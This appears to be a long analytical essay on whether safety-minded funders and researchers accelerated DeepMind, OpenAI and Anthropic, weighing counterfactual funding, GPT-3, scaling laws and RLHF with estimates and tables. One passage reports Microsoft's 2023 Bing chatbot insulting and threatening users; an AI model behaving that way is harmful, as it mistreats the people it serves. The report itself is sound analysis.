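Dai considered whether Anthropic wanted worried investors to monitor it. But as he recalls, people like him would have invested through a separate company that held their shares, and its manager would have cast all the votes. The manager was not known for worrying about catastrophic risk. Anthropic told him that such arrangements are common among start-ups. Dai believes this is true, but he pointed out that start-ups can also let the individual investors vote.

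By refusing to invest, Dai missed a return of about 350 times his money. When someone later asked whether he regretted this, he said he did not, partly because he would have struggled to spend the money well. He finds it hard to identify people or projects that he can be confident won't do more harm than good, and he has often regretted his attempts to direct resources to others. He gave the example of MIRI, which he thought should be campaigning for a pause when it was trying to build a safe AI itself. Now that it does campaign for one, he worries that it is too sure of its predictions and neglects other dangers from AI.

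Tallinn thinks the money was replaceable and that he can do good with the profits. Dai cares more about the approval that an investment conveys, and he doubts that the profits would do enough good to make up for conveying it. Someone could agree with Tallinn that the money was replaceable and still side with Dai.

But other people could learn almost nothing from Dai's refusal, because he first mentioned it in 2023, about two years after Anthropic had recruited its first staff. He had formed his opinion of Dario Amodei's views on safety from a private document and thought it would be bad manners to discuss it publicly. Until 2023, anyone deciding whether to work at Anthropic could see who had invested, but not that Dai had refused.

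### How much these statements prove

The statements are most useful for facts that only the speakers knew, because these help show whether a decision was reasonable when someone made it. Tallinn's account of his call with Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, suggests that he already had doubts about Anthropic at the time. Dai's description of the voting arrangements is also useful, although it rests on his memory.

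These statements are much weaker evidence of whether the support raised the risk, partly because almost everyone involved has something at stake. Karnofsky was defending a large grant he had overseen. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei when he made it, and she had since co-founded Anthropic. Dai gave up a fortune and has strong reason to want that choice to have been right. Tallinn's criticisms in 2023 deserve more weight than most because he was criticizing a company whose shares he owned. His later view that the investment probably did no harm is more convenient for him.

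Counting the supporters who regret their help would not tell us much either, because most of the hundreds of people who worked at the labs or recommended them have never given a public verdict. Some of them are probably content, but others have reasons to keep quiet. One researcher, who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, wrote in 2021 that people with inside experience and a poor opinion of OpenAI felt unable to speak freely, and that those who had moved to a rival also had a conflict of interest. Moskovitz was unsure how much anyone could legally disclose about the board seat. Investors who criticize a start-up also risk being left out of its next funding round.

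People's opinions of the grant also change with the news. On November 18, 2023, the day after OpenAI's board fired Altman, participants in a forum discussed the grant, which was by then more than six years old. One wrote that it still seemed like a good bet. Another had a sense of doom and thought it might prove to be a major blunder, or possibly one of the best decisions ever made.

Nobody who helped a lab has seen what would have happened if they had refused, so how much they regret helping may not match how much difference they made. A donor can feel fine about an introduction that brought AI forward by a year, for example. Tallinn's opinion that Anthropic would have found other investors deserves some weight, because he has spent years funding start-ups and knew the founders. But it is still a forecast, and the best check on it is what other investors were doing with their money in 2021.

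## Would the labs have been founded and funded anyway?

DeepMind would have struggled to find another first investor in 2010. OpenAI already had rich backers when Open Philanthropy made its grant in 2017, and it would have existed without the grant. Anthropic could probably have raised some money elsewhere in 2021, but less than Tallinn thinks. The claim that others would have funded the labs anyway is therefore weakest for DeepMind, which got the least money from the community.

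Even a lab that was bound to exist might have grown more slowly without help, or become a different kind of company.

### DeepMind in 2010

Hassabis says in an interview (Versolexis, *Demis Hassabis*) that when he started DeepMind, "almost nobody was working in AI" and everyone thought it was a dead end. An investor's blog, Tremendous, quotes him as saying that finding the first money "was very hard". The blogger says he would have turned Hassabis down too, and lists good reasons for doing so, including that DeepMind had no product, no revenue and no obvious way of getting any.

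The price Thiel paid is better evidence than stories of early rejection, which founders like to tell. Mallaby, DeepMind's historian, gave the figures at a launch event for his book, part of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Thiel paid about $2 million for half the company, which valued all of DeepMind at roughly $4 million. Google bought it for $658 million in early 2014, more than 160 times that valuation. Mallaby called Thiel's offer derisively small but said Hassabis had "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to invest. Hassabis is unlikely to have sold half the company at that price if he had had another offer.

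Thiel was hard to replace as an investor, but Yudkowsky's introduction to him may have been easier to replace. Hassabis and Legg were looking for investors and had gone to a conference that Thiel funded. Mallaby says Hassabis caught Thiel's interest by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess, then made his real pitch at Thiel's house the next day. Someone that resourceful might have met Thiel without Yudkowsky's help. To illustrate with invented odds, suppose Hassabis had an even chance of meeting Thiel on his own and, if he failed, an even chance of finding another backer. The introduction would then have made the difference between funding and no funding in one case out of four.

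The conference was harder to replace, because in 2010 few other events brought people who wanted to build AGI together with a billionaire willing to pay for it. If the community had shunned companies like DeepMind, Hassabis would have lost both the introduction to Thiel and the place where they met.

Hassabis would probably have kept trying. In the late 1990s he started a computer games company, Elixir, in London, even though Mallaby says venture capital barely existed there. One potential investor offered him a job as a currency trader instead.

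Investors also changed their minds about AI quickly. By late 2012 Thiel thought DeepMind was too mainstream, and about a year later Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to buy it. Facebook offered more than Google, according to the LessWrong *Book Review* of Mallaby's history. The Chinese search company Baidu gave the researcher Andrew Ng $100 million to research and deploy AI, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). Baidu hired Amodei for Ng's team in November 2014.

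Without Thiel, DeepMind would more likely have started two or three years later than not at all. But the delay could have done the company lasting damage, because by 2013 Hassabis would have been competing for researchers with some of the richest companies in the world. He might also have taken a job at one of them instead of founding DeepMind.

Tallinn's later investment mattered much less, because DeepMind already had other investors by then. There is little sign that any of this support changed DeepMind's character. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, and his need for computing power would have led him to a large company whoever his first investors were.

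### OpenAI in 2017

DeepMind's early funding also helped lead to OpenAI's founding. According to Mallaby at the Council on Foreign Relations, Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had invested in both of their companies. Musk told Hassabis that people could escape to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow them. Musk then said he thought he wanted to do AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind and failed, and in 2015 he and Altman set up OpenAI as a rival.

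Yudkowsky's introduction in 2010 may therefore have done more to create OpenAI than Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. The connection is weak, because Musk knew many people who could have told him about AI, and he also feared that Google would control it. But Musk was important to OpenAI from the start, whereas the grant came fifteen months after the launch.

OpenAI's promise to be safer and more public-spirited than Google was also hard to replace. It helped attract Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher who became OpenAI's chief scientist. Mallaby says emails released in Musk's lawsuit show the founders telling one another that Sutskever agreed Google was not virtuous. Another investor could have supplied the same money, but a company founded only to make a profit could not have made that appeal to him. If Musk counts as part of the safety community, the community deserves much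 more of the credit or blame for OpenAI's existence.

After looking back at messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company, though the other donors might have given more instead.

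He is almost certainly right about that, since OpenAI had already started. But most critics of the grant don't claim that it created OpenAI. One participant in the same forum discussion thought it more likely that, without the grant, OpenAI would have had less money or accepted a worse deal, and wondered why it would give up a board seat, which seemed like a big concession, if it had better options. Moskovitz answered that young companies routinely give board seats to major investors and that doing so isn't a very big concession unless the two sides are hostile.

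Another participant asked whether OpenAI would have had enough success to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion before its money ran out. The participant argued that research at the edge of a field is unpredictable. If OpenAI had run an expensive experiment in 2017 and got a poor result, whether it gave up on the idea or adjusted the settings and tried again might have depended on how much money it had left.

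The participant compared this to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for an extremely impressive AI model. Thirty million dollars buys 30 draws. The chance that all of them lose is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%, so:

> chance of at least one winner = 1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

That would be a large effect for one grant. But it assumes that OpenAI had no other money, and the participant acknowledged that the effect must be small if OpenAI had access to much more. If other funders pay for *n* draws, the grant changes the outcome only when all of theirs lose and at least one of the grant's 30 wins:

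> chance added by the grant = 0.99^n × (1 − 0.99^30)

| Money from other funders | Chance of a winner without the grant | Chance with the grant | Added by the grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 26% | 26 percentage points |
| $30 million | 26% | 45% | 19 points |
| $105 million | 65% | 74% | 9 points |
| $300 million | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| $1 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | about 0.001 points |

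According to OpenAI, its nonprofit received roughly $105 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy. With that much other funding, the grant added about 9 percentage points to the chance of success. If other donors would have replaced $20 million of the grant, it paid for only ten extra draws and added less than 3 points.

The 1% chance of winning on each draw is only an example, but no other value would make the grant look much more important. With $105 million from other funders, the grant can add at most about 9 percentage points. If the chance is 5%, the other funders' draws almost always include a winner, so the grant adds less than half a point. If it is 0.1%, thirty more draws probably include no winner, and the grant adds under 3 points.

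Moskovitz thought the urn was a bad analogy anyway. In his view, OpenAI only needed to raise another $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going until it had a model good enough to attract $1 billion, and investors ask for much less before investing the smaller amount. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, through many funding rounds, and said those rounds took an investor who got excited about the story and some smaller improvements along the way. Vicarious later earned a little money from robotics, and investors valued it less as a result.

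He also pointed to the $1 billion that OpenAI's first donors had pledged, though most of it never arrived. His main objection to the urn is better: researchers learn from failed experiments, and investors can see a model improving before it becomes famous. Amodei had noticed at Baidu that AI performance improved smoothly as models grew. If progress is that regular, luck matters less, and extra money mostly determines how soon a lab can afford the next model.

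OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of how much it would have been delayed without Open Philanthropy's grant. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was around $32 million. Open Philanthropy paid $10 million a year, almost a third of that. The whole grant would have covered a little under a year of spending at the 2017 rate, and less as costs rose. Without it, OpenAI would probably have had to raise money some months earlier or spend more cautiously for a while.

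It is unclear whether either would have slowed AI down. OpenAI would have had less to show investors in an earlier funding round, so it might have raised less. But an earlier round might also have brought in Microsoft, or a similar investor, sooner. Moskovitz said he hoped the grant had slowed things down. OpenAI would almost certainly have existed without the grant, which probably changed OpenAI's timing by months at most. The grant may have let OpenAI remain a pure nonprofit slightly longer.

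### Anthropic in 2021

Tallinn's claim about Anthropic is stronger than Moskovitz's about OpenAI, because it concerns a company that had not yet raised any money. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most alternative worlds venture capitalists would have backed Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people who left OpenAI. He was certain that Anthropic would have raised about as much without him, perhaps at a better valuation.

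Others involved, however, remember Anthropic struggling to raise money. Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) reports that venture capitalists "weren't sold on Anthropic" in 2021. The company had no public product or revenue and wanted hundreds of millions of dollars. Daniela Amodei told the magazine that people did not see AI as a "supersexy, exciting thing" to invest in. Anj Midha, an early investor in Anthropic, says he introduced the founders to 22 venture capitalists and 21 refused. According to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, a summary of his interview, most asked what GPT-3 was, and the company cut its fundraising target from $500 million to $100 million.

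Midha gave that interview to 20VC, a venture capital podcast, which advertises the 21 refusals in the title of the episode, *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026). The story makes Midha look good because he was an investor who said yes. The summary also gets the dates wrong. It says Bankman-Fried and Amazon helped complete the first round, but both invested later. Even so, Midha and Daniela Amodei both say that most investors were not interested.

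Midha's account is also hard to reconcile with Tallinn's belief that the founders did not want venture capitalists to have much influence. If the founders were willing to meet 22 venture capitalists, they can't have been avoiding venture capital altogether. They may have wanted a few such investors alongside sympathetic ones, or being turned down may have made them value sympathetic investors more.

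A start-up doesn't need most investors to like it, however, and some people outside the safety community backed Anthropic. Eric Schmidt, an investor who already knew Amodei socially, told Big Technology that he had "essentially no data" about the company's prospects and was betting on Amodei himself. Hassabis was also an early investor, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AI Directory. They might have invested more if Tallinn and Moskovitz had not invested.

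Similar start-ups give some idea of how much Anthropic could have raised without the AI safety community's support. Cohere, which former Google researchers founded to build large language models, raised $40 million from venture capitalists in September 2021. Adept, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google, raised $65 million in April 2022. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round, about three times as much as Cohere and twice as much as Adept. Its founders had built GPT-3, so they could probably have raised more than either company, but these cases suggest that investors would have funded such a team, though not necessarily with as much as Anthropic got.

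AI Directory also reports that start-ups founded by former DeepMind researchers since 2021 have raised billions. This is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would have been funded anyway, because most of that period came after ChatGPT had shown investors how popular AI could be.

Anthropic would probably still have been founded without its sympathetic investors, but with less money. Its founders were experienced and were already leaving OpenAI when Tallinn got in touch. A smaller first round would have meant fewer staff and smaller models for a year or so.

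FTX's $500 million investment in 2022 was harder to replace. Big Technology reports that the money bought 13.56% of Anthropic. If that was FTX's share when it invested, the deal valued the company at about $3.7 billion, months before ChatGPT came out. In May 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital led a round that valued Anthropic at $5 billion, according to Forbes. Most traditional venture capitalists were still staying away, and Razavi wrote two long memos to persuade her own partners. Probably few investors would have invested at three quarters of that valuation a year earlier.

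Without FTX, Anthropic would have raised only about $204 million in its first two rounds, though Google might have invested earlier to fill part of the gap. FTX's money probably sped Anthropic up more than Tallinn's or Moskovitz's did. How much of that speedup to attribute to the safety community depends on why Bankman-Fried invested. Amodei remembers him as optimistic about AI's progress and interested in safety, and the optimism alone could have been enough reason to invest.

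In an argument with Tallinn, Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, first said that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting without Tallinn and Moskovitz, but then accepted that it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists. He may have conceded too much, since so many venture capitalists turned Anthropic down. Ellen was more worried that the investments showed approval. He thought Anthropic could have lost much of its support if the whole community had opposed it because it might speed up AI.

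Ellen recognised that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders, and that the community would have given up its influence over them and its profits from the shares. He still thought it would have been better to work together to keep another AGI company from getting started. Such a boycott would have had a better chance of succeeding than one investor's refusal, for reasons that concern how to divide credit among several funders.

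How much the approval mattered depends on who would have refused to work at Anthropic without it. The first staff were mostly Amodei's colleagues from OpenAI, who had known him for years and did not need Tallinn's support to reassure them. Jack Clark, one of the founders, told Big Technology that Anthropic's path felt inevitable to insiders. Later recruits from the safety community had less basis for judging Amodei. Anthropic tried to stay below 150 employees until mid-2023, so even a dozen researchers turning it down would have been a noticeable loss.

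Ellen also suggested that investors like Tallinn could signal less approval of a company by publishing any serious doubts before they invested, which would also tell engineers what to watch for. Tallinn kept his doubts about Anthropic private, so prospective employees saw only that he had led the round. A venture capitalist could have supplied the same money without giving the impression that people worried about catastrophe approved of the company.

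Sympathetic investors may also have changed how Anthropic behaved in its first two years. When it announced its first round, Anthropic said it expected to focus on research at first, and Schmidt thought he was investing in "a very interesting research lab". Venture capitalists would probably have asked for a product sooner. But Anthropic's freedom to focus on research was short-lived. In May 2023 it raised $450 million from Spark, Google, the investment arms of Salesforce and Zoom, and others, and two months later it released its Claude chatbot.

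## How much did safety-motivated researchers speed up AI?

The safety community's money probably changed OpenAI's timing by months at most, but its people may have changed it by much more. Critics and defenders of the labs largely agree on this. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, thinks Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was quite likely the best it ever made. He also thinks the grant did almost nothing to speed up AI compared with the effective altruists and like-minded people on OpenAI's staff. Remmelt Ellen, who thinks it was a mistake for people to help start Anthropic, began his 2025 case against the company with its founders' earlier work at OpenAI.

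People may have mattered more than money because they were harder to replace. In 2019, few researchers wanted to use most of a lab's computing power to train one enormous language model, and even fewer had the authority to do it.

Estimates of how much safety-motivated researchers sped up AI range from a few days to three years. Most of the argument is about the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, scaling laws, and RLHF.

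### GPT-2 and GPT-3

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. In 2018 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, made the first GPT by training a transformer, a kind of neural network invented at Google, on a large amount of text. The model got little attention.

According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei's safety team had been using human feedback to train an AI in a simple world like a video game. Amodei wanted to try the same thing with a system that could discuss human values, but the first GPT was too weak for that. He joined forces with Radford, who collected more text while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

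Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. But Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the co-founder Greg Brockman supported him. GPT-3 came out in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two authors listed on the GPT-3 paper, later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei.

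The group had several reasons for thinking this would make AI safer. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, one says the "whole reason" for scaling the models up was that smaller ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Another says the safety team took on the work because forecasts of AI progress would help people take safety seriously. According to Hao, Amodei also argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but hold back the result, to give it time to make the model safe before less careful rivals caught up.

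Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group had held two beliefs more strongly than most people at OpenAI: that more computing power would keep improving the models almost without limit, and that the models would need something besides scale. OpenAI could act on the first belief without waiting to act on the second.

The models soon helped OpenAI raise and earn money. In April 2019 a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 persuaded Bill Gates, who Hao says was the last person at Microsoft opposed to its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion. In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers, sooner than Amodei had wanted. An improved version, GPT-3.5, became the basis of ChatGPT.

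However, the safety researchers did not start this line of work. When a commenter on a 2023 post by Paul Christiano claimed that OpenAI had developed GPT as a way to make AI safe, another replied that transformers came from ordinary language researchers at Google and that Radford's first GPT had nothing to do with alignment. The first commenter conceded the point. Sutskever also wanted to scale transformers, so OpenAI would probably have built larger models even without Amodei's group, but in the smaller steps that its sceptics preferred.

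### The scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist working part-time at OpenAI, published the scaling laws with Amodei, Brown, Sam McCandlish and others. These four became four of Anthropic's seven co-founders. The paper measured improvement by a model's error in predicting text. For computing power, the relationship has this form:

> prediction error = constant × (computing power)^−k

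If *k* is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the error falls by 11%. Another tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. Each improvement takes ten times as much computing power as the one before, but a lab can measure the curve on small models and estimate how good a large one will be before paying to train it.

Kaplan later wrote in a statement to the US Senate that the computing power used for the largest models had been growing tenfold each year. A forecast of what such growth will achieve is useful both to people preparing for dangerous AI and to people deciding whether to pay for a bigger model. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, the results helped justify training GPT-3.

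The blogger henryaj argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that companies would not have wanted to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model without knowing how such models scale. Ellen's main complaint is that the team published the results. He thinks that anyone who wanted gradual progress should not have shown competitors that scaling worked.

The publication itself may not have mattered much. GPT-3 came out four months later and demonstrated the same thing far more vividly. Even then, interest surged only after people started posting examples on Twitter of what GPT-3 could do, according to the think tank Rethink Priorities. The idea also spread through people changing jobs. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling language models, three months before the paper appeared.

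### RLHF

RLHF is useful when people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. Christiano, Amodei, Brown, Jan Leike and others published an early version in 2017. They showed people pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a separate network to predict the answers, then trained the AI to get high scores from that network. The AI learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots, although people had judged less than 1% of what it did.

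Christiano describes the rest of the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He and Radford tried the method on a language model in 2017, but the results weren't good enough to scale up. Irving started a bigger team the next year and finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Other OpenAI staff, led by Ryan Lowe, then applied it to products.

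Christiano meant this work as a first step towards solving harder alignment problems, but RLHF also made language models easier to sell. A model trained only to predict text will continue whatever a user types, so getting a useful answer takes careful wording. After RLHF, the model usually treats what the user types as an instruction to follow, and it is less likely to embarrass the company that sells it.

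But a company can do this without RLHF, by training a model to imitate good answers written by people or the best of the model's own answers. How much RLHF sped up AI therefore depends partly on how much worse chatbots would have been without it.

### Was anyone else ready to scale?

Amodei's team expected another company to scale up language models soon if OpenAI didn't. Ellen disputes this. He thinks no other company was prepared to train transformers on so much text, and that OpenAI might have run out of computing power if GPT-2 hadn't helped it win Microsoft's investment. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

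He relies heavily on Hao's reporting. After GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders weren't interested when researchers there asked for more resources, so the researchers had to scrape together computing power themselves. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have received $1 billion for such an expensive technology without a clear account of what it was for. Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not put unlimited money into scaling until after ChatGPT.

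Google's models are a good test of this argument. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) gives figures for several of them and for GPT-3. An operation here is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

| Model | Developer | Date of training | Chips | Days | Total operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 | Google | September 2019 | 512 | 20 | 0.4 × 10^23 |
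| Meena | Google | December 2019 | 1,024 | 30 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 10,000 | 14.8 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Switch Transformer | Google | October 2020 | 1,024 | 27 | 0.8 × 10^23 |

Hao writes that before GPT-3, researchers considered a model large if it took a few dozen chips to train. That may have been true at universities, but Google had already used more than 1,000 chips to train its chatbot Meena. GPT-3 took only 2.8 times as much computation as Meena. If the computing power used for the largest models was growing tenfold each year, as Kaplan said, the industry would have closed that gap in five or six months.

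But Google didn't close the gap in computation between Meena and GPT-3. Ten months after Meena, it used even less to train the Switch Transformer. Google had also built Meena for conversation, with only 2.6 billion parameters, whereas GPT-3 could attempt many tasks it had no special training for. Google could have trained a model like GPT-3 by early 2020 but apparently saw no strong reason to, which partly supports Ellen's view.

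Other companies then followed OpenAI fairly quickly. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Meta's equivalent came 23 months after GPT-3. By the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022, there were at least nine other models in GPT-3's class, including Google's PaLM and one from the Chinese company Baidu.

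These later models don't show what would have happened without GPT-3, though, because their developers knew about it. The safety community also contributed to Gopher, the fastest response. Irving said that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived because its researchers wanted to use them for alignment, and that GPT-3 gave the project a further push. If safety researchers had not worked on language models, both OpenAI and DeepMind might have moved more slowly.

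Rethink Priorities tried to estimate when people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3. It combined three guesses and gave them different weights:

- The average trend in computing power pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 (weight 30%).
- The same trend, adjusted because the largest models are usually well above average, pointed to July 2020, two months after GPT-3 (weight 50%).
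- A researcher who had trained large language models thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs forward by about a year (weight 20%).

> (0.3 × 25) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × 12) ≈ 11 months

The 90% range was 5 to 17 months. The result depends heavily on the weights, because the two guesses based on computing power are almost two years apart. The researchers also guessed that knowing about GPT-3 had sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

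Safety concerns also slowed the spread of these models a little. OpenAI took about nine months to release GPT-2 in full, and Rethink Priorities thinks OpenAI could have published GPT-3 about four months sooner. DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher for longer. But an OpenAI employee said of the GPT-3 delay that a matter of months didn't really count, and outsiders had recreated GPT-2 from what OpenAI had already published.

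Ellen's "few years" therefore looks too long for the models themselves. It is more plausible for a popular chatbot, since Google had its Meena chatbot in 2019 and had still not released a rival when ChatGPT came out three years later. But that delay came from Google's decisions about what to release, and a start-up with a good enough model could have decided differently.

### The argument over ChatGPT

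In his post, published two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano argued that RLHF wasn't very important to AI companies' profits yet, because imitation worked nearly as well and developers could fix obvious problems in cruder ways. He thought that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. He expected safety research overall to account for a small part of AI progress, because few people did it and they weren't trying to speed up AI.

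Christiano's main critic in the comments was almost certainly Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, though Christiano's later footnote calls him only "Oliver". Habryka was surprised to read this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect because he saw it as almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

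Habryka also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon. He wrote that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab had set up its own version except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. The gap was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a chatbot, was easy to use, and surprised people who hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. He also thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's help. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if Christiano had warned him that RLHF would make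 AI more profitable.

Participants compared OpenAI models to see how much RLHF had helped. Text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, was also trained with RLHF. A developer who used them most days noticed a much clearer improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 than from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. Another user found ChatGPT far better at conversation than text-davinci-002. OpenAI may have made other changes between the models, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

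In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the episode suggests that RLHF mattered more for preventing terrible answers than for producing good ones, and preventing them is important to a large company that wants to protect its reputation. But one participant thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, because earlier models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as much. The episode is only weak evidence for Habryka's view.

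Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreement when they discussed the money. Habryka estimated total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large technology companies' internal spending. Christiano hadn't realised Habryka was counting so broadly. Against that total, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was happy to accept.

He guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, and an increase in a single year by less than one. He didn't give a calculation, but a simple one comes out close to his answer. Suppose investment doubles every year. An increase of 2% then puts it about a week and a half ahead of schedule, and an increase of 5% puts it a little under four weeks ahead:

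> time gained = log(1 + increase) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If only half of AI progress comes from investment and the rest would have happened anyway, the gain falls to between about five days and two weeks. If investment grows by 50% a year instead of doubling, the gain is about 70% larger, because investment would have taken longer to reach the same level without the extra money.

Christiano acknowledged that ChatGPT had sped up AI in other ways too. Overall, he guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

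Habryka estimated a speedup of 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that much of the extra money would go directly towards building AGI, so each dollar would speed up AGI three to five times as much as an average dollar invested in AI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between the labs much fiercer, which raised his average estimate further.

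So the two broadly agreed about the amount of money and differed mostly about what it would pay for and how companies would react. Habryka said his figure wasn't enormously far from Christiano's. But both were estimating the effect of ChatGPT, not of RLHF alone. If RLHF accounts for half of that effect, then by Habryka's figures it brought AGI forward by four to eight weeks. Christiano would put its share much lower, since he thought imitation would have worked almost as well.

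Habryka was probably closer to the truth about competition, because Google reacted to ChatGPT with alarm and reorganised its AI research. But if another chatbot would have caused the same reaction in mid-2023, ChatGPT brought the new money forward by several months and did not create all of it.

### The stronger case against the researchers

Christiano thought his critics were focusing on the wrong work. In the same discussion, he wrote that the big argument for a harmful effect comes from "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models, not the RLHF stuff". By his account, then, the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 is harder to defend than RLHF, the technique he is known for.

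He also conceded that most of the research he had hoped to build on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and only began to work with later models. He had expected it to succeed with models about 100 times smaller. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on ideas that didn't need such large models.

In a footnote added long after the original post, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

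In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture replied to Christiano's post. It argued that an obvious idea can go unused for years when few people are working at the frontier, so Christiano shouldn't assume that others would soon have developed RLHF. It also warned that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own. If twenty researchers each brought AGI forward by four days, it would arrive 80 days sooner, provided their contributions didn't overlap.

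Conjecture's other, weaker argument is that a small early gain has large effects later because AI progress is roughly exponential. If progress follows a steady exponential curve, starting a week early means reaching every later level only a week early, even though the gap in capability grows. An early gain saves more time later only if it also makes progress faster from then on, for example by attracting researchers and investors who would otherwise have stayed away.

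GPT-3 and ChatGPT probably did attract such people, which is one reason to take Greenblatt's much larger estimate seriously. He thinks that people with effective altruist or similar motives sped up AI by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI. He did not explain how he arrived at this figure, and said it tended to be higher than those of other people he talked to. He also said that the grant was not responsible for most of these people working there, so critics can't count the whole speedup as harm caused by the grant.

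### How the estimates compare

The estimates differ so much partly because they are estimates of different things. Some concern the date of AGI, and others the date of a particular kind of model or product. They also differ in what is assumed never to have existed, which ranges from one man's research to an entire company.

| Estimate by | What is assumed not to have happened | What would have come later | Delay |
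| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | AGI | 8–16 weeks |
| Rethink Priorities | Other labs learning about GPT-3 | Large language models at DeepMind and Google | 6 months (range 1–18) |
| Greenblatt | Effective altruists and similar people working at OpenAI | Advanced AI | 6 months to 3 years |
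| Ellen | OpenAI's existence | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |

Christiano's estimate of a few days and Greenblatt's estimate of three years could both be right, because Christiano's is for a single researcher and Greenblatt's is for a whole group over a longer period. Ellen's figure covers everyone at OpenAI, including people such as Altman and Radford who did not come from the safety community.

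Building GPT-3 earlier also doesn't bring AGI forward by the same amount of time. Christiano argued that if companies had scaled up more slowly, chips would have kept improving, and progress would have been faster once companies realised what they could build. Ellen objected that chips improve partly because AI companies buy them, and that Nvidia increased production as demand grew. It still seems likely that progress would have partly caught up, since computer games, cryptocurrency and other kinds of AI also created demand for chips.

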